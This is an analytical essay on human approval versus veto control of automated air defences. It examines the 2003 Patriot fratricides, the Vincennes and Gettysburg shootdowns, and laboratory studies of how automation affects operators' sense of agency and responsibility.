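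Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. Several dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls to radar control planes to get the battery to break its lock.

It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that it had locked on in preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a shot. But the evidence for this is thin. Riggs, who was with the battery, told CBS News that everyone thought they were under mortar attack when the American missile struck, and the story of earlier mortar fire could be a garbled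 version of that.

Patriot did not fire, so the incident is not evidence of how well either mode works. However, the F-16 pilot, who fired by pressing the trigger, also attacked a friendly unit, probably believing it was an Iraqi missile site.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they kept the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this added an approval step to a system that worked by veto.

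Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission near Karbala. Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, reports that Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile. It looked more credible than the many false tracks the soldiers had seen. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and the predicted point of impact was Echo's own position. With seconds left, an officer at the battalion command post ordered Echo to ready its launchers. Two missiles launched before anyone could check the track's speed.

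According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. He either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The launch was more deliberate in Central Command's version. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that, according to the official summary, two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details.

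Hawley's version seems more likely. His team read documents from the boards of inquiry, and Riggs's sources had already described an order to ready the launchers followed by an automated launch. Hawley also considers that order to have amounted to an order to engage, so a short official summary could easily have reported it as one. But the evidence is poor because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

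If Hawley is right, the shot fits neither approval nor veto. It needed a human action, as under approval, because the system would not have fired with the launchers on standby. But the tactical director did not knowingly approve the shot. After his order, the system would fire unless someone stopped it. He thought he still had to decide whether to fire, but the only decision left was whether to intervene.

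There was very little time to abort the engagement after launch. CBS News reported that White radioed that he could see the missiles, and that Navy officials told his father it was probably over within four seconds. An Army board nevertheless decided that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's conclusion hindsight bias.

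Accounts also differ on what the operators were looking at. Central Command and Riggs both describe a real aircraft with the wrong symbol. In his 2017 account, Hawley says radar interference had produced a track where there was no object. He says the interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. Checking the track's speed would probably have exposed the mistake if the track was the jet, but a phantom's data might have looked just like a missile's, and a careful operator could still have fired.

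### Where the ten seconds came from

The closest published match for Cummings's figure is in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. Hawley writes that decision times against ballistic missiles are very short, and gives "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado. Cummings's papers appeared in 2004 and 2006, so this can't be her source. Hawley and Cummings may both have drawn on earlier Army material, but Hawley cites no source for the number.

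Hawley's figure of ten seconds also conflicts with the British board's figure of a minute. The two could be compatible if the minute began when the symbol appeared and the ten seconds began later, perhaps after the IFF check, but neither Hawley nor the Ministry of Defence says when the timing started. The British figure deserves more weight for the Tornado because the board was investigating that shootdown and had statements from British and American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions the time in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

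Published accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown refer to seconds but give no figure for the operators' decision time. Ten seconds may well be a realistic veto window when Patriot is in automatic mode and a ballistic missile is close. But there is no good evidence that either aircraft was lost because an operator let a ten-second countdown run out.

### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley reports that 18% of US Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides, meaning attacks on friendly forces. That is two out of eleven; the other nine were successful shots at Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so few cases, the percentage is a poor guide to how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war. If the engagements were independent and each had the same chance of being a fratricide, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. CBS News counts twelve engagements,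 three of them with American or allied planes, which gives 25%. But that count seems to include the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

The rate also depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles were in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. About one sortie in 20,500 ended in a Patriot shootdown, but when friendly aircraft so outnumber enemy missiles, even rare errors can make up a large share of the shots. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a convincing false missile track, operators would have seen about four false missiles alongside nine real ones.

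With two errors in eleven (18%), approval would leave 4.5 real threats unengaged for every wrong shot it prevented, compared with 19 in the example of 100 tracks. The error rate among all the targets Patriot put forward was probably even higher, since the eleven include only those it fired at, and Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. A high error rate strengthens the case for approval in a war like that one, when almost everything in the air is friendly. It does not show that crews behave worse under veto, because a crew probably approved one of the two wrong shots and the other followed a misunderstood order.

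### What the inquiries blamed

Hawley's work on the shootdowns began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. Vane complained of a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation", and wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

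Their explanation starts long before the war, with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated many functions and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators learned little about it in training. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its organisational culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

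The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Its own board criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills" and judged the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley is careful about blaming the crews, since they mostly did what the Army had taught them.

The British board, the science board and Hawley covered different ground, but their diagnoses overlap.

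| | Ministry of Defence | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | The Tornado | All three incidents | The two shootdowns |
| Identification | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq; a fault in the Tornado's IFF; no Mode 1 codes at the battery | Poor performance by Mode 4, familiar from exercises | Known problems with classification |
| Wider air picture | No direct link to battalion headquarters | Weak links between Patriot and other systems | Two people in a van with too little awareness of the situation |
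| Crews | Training in generic threats, with little on false alarms | Training to trust the software | Rote drills, inexperience and uncritical trust |
| Remedy for Patriot | US action, with British liaison officers to follow it up | More operator oversight and control | Soldiers as the real decision makers, with more expertise |

There had been plenty of warning. CBS News reports that Patriots with simulated missiles had "friendly fire" problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one case would have destroyed four F-16s. Riggs quotes an internal Army report saying that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and the soldiers said they had nearly shot down a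 Navy F-18.

### Did the crews feel less responsible?

No published account records how responsible the crews felt. Riggs describes euphoria after the F/A-18 launch, but the soldiers then thought they had destroyed a missile aimed at them. Nathan White's father said he wished he could talk to the soldiers but didn't know whether he could put their hearts at ease, so he was assuming that they felt guilty. He also told The Washington Post that he did not hold them responsible, which is about blame, and Vane's complaint about trust is about what crews believed. Neither describes how responsible the crews felt. The crews may have told investigators more, but the science board's full report and the Army boards' reports are secret.

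Without testimony, the best evidence for a moral buffer would be careless conduct that the other explanations can't account for. Those explanations can account for the conduct of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement, whatever the crew felt about their responsibilities. It also thought that a wider air picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

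A conscientious crew would have had few ways to check. In an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) notes that the battery had no Mode 1 codes or data link, so it relied on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft. The radio relay would probably have been too slow for the crew to consult battalion headquarters during the supposed attack. McCarthy faults headquarters for not using the relay beforehand to send narrower missile criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

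The crew could still have waited, and a moral buffer might have made them less inclined to wait. But they believed that a missile was coming at their own radar, and the Army had trained them to fire early. Waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong. They had a strong reason to fire even if they felt fully responsible for the shot.

If Hawley is right, a buffer explains even less about the F/A-18 shootdown. An officer who did not know that the order would launch a missile cannot have been swayed by a sense that the machine carried the moral burden of the launch. A buffer is more plausible on Central Command's version, since people at two batteries and a command post might each have left some responsibility to the others. However, the summary mentions only their growing confidence that they were tracking a real missile.

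According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 in White's flight also turned into a ballistic missile symbol on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo's, waited to examine the flight data, and held their fire. Both batteries used the same kind of weapon, so time is the most obvious explanation for the better result, although Alpha was also further from the front.

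The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Patriot was as automated as it had been the day before, so the crew's restraint suggests that their trust had changed. They may also have felt more responsible if they had learned of White's death by then, but Riggs does not report whether they had.

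Trust in the computer and a moral buffer are hard to tell apart because both can lead an operator to fire. The operator may think the computer is probably right, which is automation bias, or may think that being right is the computer's responsibility, which is a moral buffer. A culture of trusting the system without question could encourage either. The shootdowns therefore don't refute Cummings, but they offer direct evidence of misclassification, missing identification, isolation, poor training and haste, and none of a lowered sense of responsibility.

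The shootdowns also give little reason to trust operator approval as a safeguard. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had to act before the missile could launch, and had a minute to decide, but they accepted the computer's classification.

### What changed afterwards

Keeping the launchers on standby failed within days. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there were no more Patriot launches in that phase of the war, but also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Crews often have too little time to ask for permission before a ballistic missile hits, so the rule prevented wrong shots largely by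 taking Patriot out of action. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. They address the fault that the Tornado's crew could not see, and would help whichever mode a battery was in.

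The US Army tried to give operators more control by writing new Patriot software and adding a fire coordination centre at battalion level. There, a larger team with a better air picture would make firing decisions instead of two people in a van. The Army tested both changes in 2006, with Hawley's team as evaluators. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had not met their training goals before the test, so the result is a poor measure of the new design, but it suggests that new software and a new command post were not enough without better-trained people.

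By 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, added further oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

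More recent losses over Kuwait should not count as evidence on this point until more is known. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdown of three F-15Es during fighting with Iran to Kuwaiti air defences, but did not mention Patriot. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles.

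## Naval air defence with human and automatic firing

A warship's crew can set its air defences to fire only if an operator approves or to fire unless an operator vetoes, much as a Patriot crew can, but a missile that gets through may sink the ship. Two American cruisers with the Aegis combat system have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, and USS Gettysburg destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. People decided to fire on the airliner, although a common account holds that automation shot it down. The evidence on the Gettysburg also points to a human decision.

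### What makes Aegis and Phalanx fire

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers, and can track more than 100 targets at once. *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper (Montgomery, 2019), explains that operators program it beforehand with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a radar contact's position, course, speed and friend-or-foe (IFF) reply. Aegis compares each contact with the rules, classifies it, works out how to hit it and selects a weapon. It can then fire unless the person monitoring it vetoes.

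The US Navy normally lets Aegis fire only with human approval. It requires a deliberate human step before launch, through both the doctrine statements and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the launchers. The operators Montgomery interviewed thought a human should always decide whether to fire, and that this person should be the commanding officer. They also distrusted automatic operation. They did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and they knew that weather and coastlines can make a radar show contacts that don't exist.

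The captain is therefore responsible for the default, and can change it as the threat changes. But a launch can depend on both a firing rule and a switch that enables the launchers. If the rule already permits automatic fire, enabling the launchers could presumably release a missile at once, as readying a launcher probably did in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles that get past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, it finds a threat, tracks it and fires without a further command, unless someone stops it. In manual mode, it tracks the threat but fires only when an operator presses a button. The crew sets the mode on the captain's authority.

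### How long an operator has

A sea-skimming missile stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. For a radar 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 25 kilometres away, based on a standard approximation, 4.12 × (√15 + √5).

The rest of this example uses round, invented figures. The crew aims to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and the ship's radar and computers need 10 seconds to establish a track and prepare a launch. Let *R* be the range at which the radar detects the missile, *r* the distance at which the interceptor meets it, *v* and *u* the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and *s* the machine's preparation time. The time left for a human decision is (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*u* − *s*.

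| Missile speed | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 15 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 52 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 m/s (about three times the speed of sound) | 5 seconds | None; already 5 seconds too late |

In 52 seconds, a practised operator could check a track's speed and IFF reply and ask a colleague about it. Five seconds is enough to react to a prompt but hardly enough to examine anything. An operator who must approve firing would probably have to press the button immediately, and one with a veto would probably let the system fire. Montgomery illustrates the danger with a hypothetical attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require permission to fire, missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, and the crew has less than five seconds between the call to battle stations and impact.

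Phalanx has even less time. If the gun can reach 2 kilometres, the slower missile crosses that distance in about seven seconds and the faster one in two. A captain who wants the gun to stop such missiles has little choice but to set it to automatic before they appear.

Houthi fire in the Red Sea has sometimes left sailors "just seconds" to decide, Fortune (2024) reported. But an aircraft flying at height appears on radar much further away than a sea-skimming missile and usually flies more slowly, so the captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes.

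### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The first missile hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship detected it.

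Aegis did not classify the airliner as a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the report that nobody had ever claimed that the system could identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was.

The crew mislabelled the airliner as an F-14. Under standing directives, ships treated every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner that label as it crossed the coast. A few minutes later, another operator saw a military IFF code on a separate display and announced a possible F-14, because US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Someone then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen that the ship's senior officers used.

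Aegis never recorded the military code for the airliner. The separate IFF display showed signals from an area that its operator had to move by hand, and he had first set it on Bandar Abbas. Crowe thought unusual atmospheric conditions might have carried a signal from another aircraft there.

The crew also misreported the aircraft's height and speed. The table compares the Vincennes's recorded data at about the time of launch with what the crew reported to their superiors later that day.

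| | Recorded data | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF code | Civilian-type code only | F-14 code as well |

These mistakes soon reached the public. Crowe first described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

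The claim that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out falling altitudes over an internal circuit. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, noted in another endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report that the petty officer's console would have shown a steady climb. Crist thought the most likely explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already sure of what is happening may reject data that don't fit. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made them.

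The machine's track numbering may have added to the confusion. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the old number was later assigned to another aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. One operator called up that aircraft's track for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. The aircraft's speed was close to the 445 knots that the ship wrongly reported for the airliner, though this could be a coincidence.

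Captain Will Rogers was mostly occupied with the gunboats and relied on his officers for information about aircraft. His air-defence adviser proposed firing at 20 miles, and the regional commander agreed if the ship gave warnings first. Rogers let the aircraft come closer, apparently because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. An officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft kept coming and answered none of the warnings. Rogers ordered fire when it was about 10 miles away, roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned that it might be a threat.

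The missile system supervisor asked another officer to confirm the order aloud before pressing a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE". If nobody had acted, the airliner would have flown on to Dubai, so the error can't be explained by a default of firing unless someone vetoes it.

Automation bias does not explain the shootdown well either. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's computers. The crew trusted one another's reports over correct data on their own consoles. But Aegis made that data harder to find, because its large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended adding an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

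It is less clear that an automatic system would have spared the airliner. The aircraft was approaching from Iran, labelled as presumed hostile, and might have matched a broadly written doctrine statement. Crowe thought nothing in the sensor data clearly ruled out an F-14, and that the false altitude reports were unlikely to have settled the captain's decision. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. If Crist was right, a better display could have saved the aircraft without changing how the ship fired.

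The crew of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, were also watching the airliner. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because of how it would pass his ship and partly because he had detected no radar signals from it. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a flight for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Each captain had to act before his ship would fire, and the two judged the same aircraft differently.

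Rogers may have leaned towards firing partly because of the attack on the Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had hit with missiles in the Gulf the year before. New rules of engagement issued after that attack stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. Fogarty named the memory of the Stark among the pressures on Rogers. In such a setting, commanders may feel that holding fire is the choice they would have to answer for, even when the system fires only with approval.

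Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran, and the Secretary of Defense had Central Command withdraw the only letter of censure it had issued. These findings are little evidence of how responsible the crew felt. One operator, who recalled seeing 7,800 feet on his display, told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." He was talking about the figure, though, and its conflict with the tapes may have troubled him as much as the deaths did.

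### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, the carrier group's air-defence ship, mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one interceptor at each. The first crew ejected just before an interceptor hit their jet, and the other interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

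Investigators attributed the shots to the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their judgement that the "decision to shoot was wrong" given everything available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they also called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". Neither account mentions automatic firing. The parts of the investigation that the Navy withheld might describe the exact settings, but the published findings are consistent with the captain having approved the shots.

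The crew had much poorer information than the Vincennes crew. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The ship's IFF equipment was not working properly, and the watch team didn't know. A Navy official told reporters that the problem came from a software fault that affected other ships too. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

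On this evidence, automation bias is more plausible here than on the Vincennes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on information from the ship's technology. They also found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Requiring a human decision did not prevent it, because the captain had a false picture of the situation and his team failed to correct it.

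Hodges's superiors also had a veto. He could fire on his own authority, but they could order him to stop. The two launches came about a minute apart, and investigators thought the admiral commanding the carrier group should have prevented the second. Someone had called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Both missiles had launched well before then, so only a very quick order could have helped the second jet.

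The Navy thus faulted people for failing to stop a shot as well as for ordering one. Breaking Defense reports that investigators found some culpability throughout the chain of command but blamed Hodges most. Omission bias could explain this, since he acted and the others did not. But he also commanded the ship that fired and had the most direct control over it, which would justify more blame without any bias.

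Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, was much further from the decision. When he endorsed the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group. A formal endorsement is weak evidence of what someone feels, but it shows that an officer can accept responsibility for a shot they did not order.

The consequences for those involved are unclear. A Navy official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* said that "accountability actions" had covered all the operators involved. These actions could range from removing a watch qualification to military justice proceedings, but the official declined to make the details public. Hodges left his post in January 2025. Press reports say he was "relieved", a word the Navy also uses for routine handovers. U.S. Fleet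 Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives "loss of confidence" as the reason for removing the Truman's captain after a collision, but makes no such statement about Hodges.

Both captains ordered fire at aircraft they wrongly thought hostile, but the inquiries blamed only Hodges of the Gettysburg, even though his ship had faulty equipment and the Vincennes had correct data. This is partly because the inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, by the information he used, most of which came from his officers. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the ship's problems. Other differences may also have mattered, such as the gunboat battle around the Vincennes and the Gettysburg having fired on its own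 side. How severely an inquiry treats a captain is therefore weak evidence of whether the weapon worked by approval or veto.

### Switching on automatic fire in advance

Both captains decided about a particular aircraft, whereas a captain who switches on automatic fire decides about a kind of target, perhaps hours before anything arrives. If the system then shoots down a friendly aircraft, one could argue that the captain is just as responsible for that earlier choice as they would have been for ordering the shot.

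This view has considerable merit. A captain who enables a rule to fire at fast, low, inbound tracks has chosen to let the ship shoot at whatever fits that description. The captain can make that choice calmly, with advice, and can weigh the expected missile threat against the risk to friendly aircraft nearby. Rogers had only a few minutes to decide, while gunboats were attacking. A decision made early may be more careful, and a captain who makes it can hardly blame the machine for following the rule.

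The reply is that the captain chooses the mode without seeing the target. The captain may know that a few friendly aircraft could match the rule, but not that this particular aircraft will, or that its transponder has failed. If the rule was sensible when the captain enabled it, the captain took a justified risk and was unlucky, which is different from examining a friendly aircraft and deciding to shoot at it.

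Bode and Watts (2021) give some support to this reply in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems. They argue that human control matters most at the specific point of using a weapon, and that meaningful control requires people to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. A captain setting a mode can in principle meet the first condition, although the operators Montgomery interviewed had trouble understanding how the rules interact. The captain can also understand the situation at the time of setting the mode, but cannot scrutinise a choice that the machine has not yet made.

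However, Bode and Watts contrast use with earlier stages that include research and development, which are much further from the target than a captain choosing a mode at sea. The captain knows the area, the mission and the ship's faults, and can normally change the setting. This suggests a captain is responsible for keeping automatic fire on as well as switching it on.

On the evening before the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the carrier group sent strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised Hodges enough that he raised concerns with his superiors. Suppose he had enabled automatic fire that afternoon against fast inbound tracks that gave no IFF reply. The rule might have been reasonable when he expected few friendly aircraft near the ship and thought the IFF worked, but the same rule would have been dangerous by the time the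 jets came in to land. He could have reviewed it once the plan changed, even though he could not have foreseen those two tracks.

The captain's responsibility for choosing the mode also need not reduce anyone else's. An officer at a console who sees that the system is about to fire on a friendly aircraft, and has time to stop it, knows something about the target that the captain did not know when choosing the mode. Assigning all the responsibility to the captain would give the officer an excuse for not intervening. The Gettysburg investigators accepted no such excuse from the people who could have stopped the captain. But if the missile leaves the officer only two seconds to act, the officer could have done little, and the choice of mode deserves much more of the scrutiny.

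The argument that responsibility moves to mode selection therefore works best for accountability. An inquiry can ask why the captain enabled a rule, what the captain knew about its errors, and why it stayed on. Cummings is concerned with felt responsibility, and a captain may be fully accountable for a shot yet feel little responsibility for it, having chosen the mode hours before and never seen the target. The captain might equally feel worse, having had time to choose differently. Neither shootdown settles this, because in both cases the evidence suggests that a captain ordered the shot.

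## An autopilot experiment on the sense of agency

The inquiries into these shootdowns reconstructed what operators did but recorded very little about what they felt. Psychologists can measure feelings more directly in a laboratory, although the stakes are much lower. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) studied how an autopilot affects the sense of agency, or the feeling of having caused an event. Participants' sense of agency weakened with each increase in automation, even when they still had to press the final button. The experiment bears on only part of Cummings's claim, and questionnaires about moral responsibility address the rest more closely.

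### Intentional binding

People who cause an event tend to judge that it followed their action sooner than it did, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. Patrick Haggard, a co-author of the autopilot study, first reported it with colleagues in 2002. Their participants pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and used a rotating clock hand to report when either the keypress or the tone had happened.

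*Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants placed the keypress 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when they timed each event on its own, so the gap between them seemed to last only 189 milliseconds. When the researchers instead made the participant's finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the gap seemed to last 308 milliseconds.

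This measure is appealing because it is indirect. People who rate their own agency may give the answer that makes them look good, or infer it from what they know about the machine. They would find it much harder to slant an estimate of a delay if they didn't know what the researcher will infer from it. Many researchers therefore treat binding as a measure of the *feeling* of agency and ratings as a measure of the *judgement* of agency.

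### Four autopilot settings

The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned route until another aircraft appeared in its path. The computer marked the second aircraft with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The table shows what the participant and the computer did at each setting, with the nearest level on the ten-level scale.

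| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant | 1 |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant | 4 |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Participant | 5 |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | 7 |

A green light and a short sound marked engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between their keypress and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did this nine times at each setting, three times for each delay. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

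With each step up in automation, participants estimated the delay to be longer, *F*(3,36) = 26.15, and gave lower ratings of causal involvement, *F*(3,36) = 46.20. *F* compares the size of the differences between settings with how much those differences vary between participants. If automation had no effect, *F* would exceed about 4.4 less than 1% of the time, so both effects are very clear for such a small group.

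Participants also tended to give longer estimates at the settings where they gave lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84. Berberian and colleagues take this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation uses only four points, one per setting. Any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four settings, even if they are otherwise unrelated, so boredom might have correlated with the estimates just as well.

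Automation clearly affected the estimates at the two longer delays, but its effect at 750 milliseconds was not significant. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding works within a "window of opportunity" that depends on how quickly people expect a system to respond. A simpler possible explanation is that automation lengthened every estimate by a similar percentage. A 10% increase would add 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but only 75 at the shortest, and a difference that small would be hard to detect with so few trials.

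### The final button press

When the computer chose and entered the heading, the participant approved it by pressing a button to engage it. The aircraft did not turn until the participant pressed the button, just as under full operator control, but participants judged the delay to be longer and felt less causally involved than they did under full control. Their sense of agency was already lower when the computer only chose the heading and they did everything else by hand.

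An operator who must press a button before a weapon fires may therefore still feel little agency over the shot if the machine chose the target. This supports, at least for agency, Cummings's view that the effects of automation grow as the machine takes over more of the decision. It also suggests that veto systems are less distinctive, because operators already lose some agency when the system still needs their consent.

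The participants' lower ratings of causal involvement at the higher settings may have been accurate, since they did less of the work. They also had no reason to refuse the headings the computer proposed, which would avoid the conflict. Air-defence operators who sometimes reject a nomination make a decision each time they press the button, and might keep more of their sense of agency.

A later experiment on decisions points the other way. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analysed data from 34 people who pressed a left or right arrow key to avoid a moving cloud of dots. On some trials the participants chose the direction, and on others the computer chose and they had to press the key it had picked. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay.

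Participants underestimated the delay by 151 milliseconds when the computer chose and by 137 when they chose, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the computer did not display its confidence, the figures were 156 and 121, a significant difference. By this measure, participants felt more agency when they carried out the computer's choice.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Physical effort cannot explain the conflict, because participants in the autopilot study turned the same wheel and pressed the same button at the first two settings. The only difference was that the computer chose the heading at the second. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflects how much mental effort people put into a task. If so, a change in binding may not always mean a change in agency. They did not collect agency ratings, which might have shown whether participants also judged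 themselves to be more in control.

### No veto and no victim

The autopilot study did not test level 6, the veto, which is the level that matters most for Cummings's argument about weapons. Participants under full automation could only watch, whereas an operator with a veto can intervene. That operator's sense of agency could fall between the levels found under approval and full automation, or be as strong as under approval.

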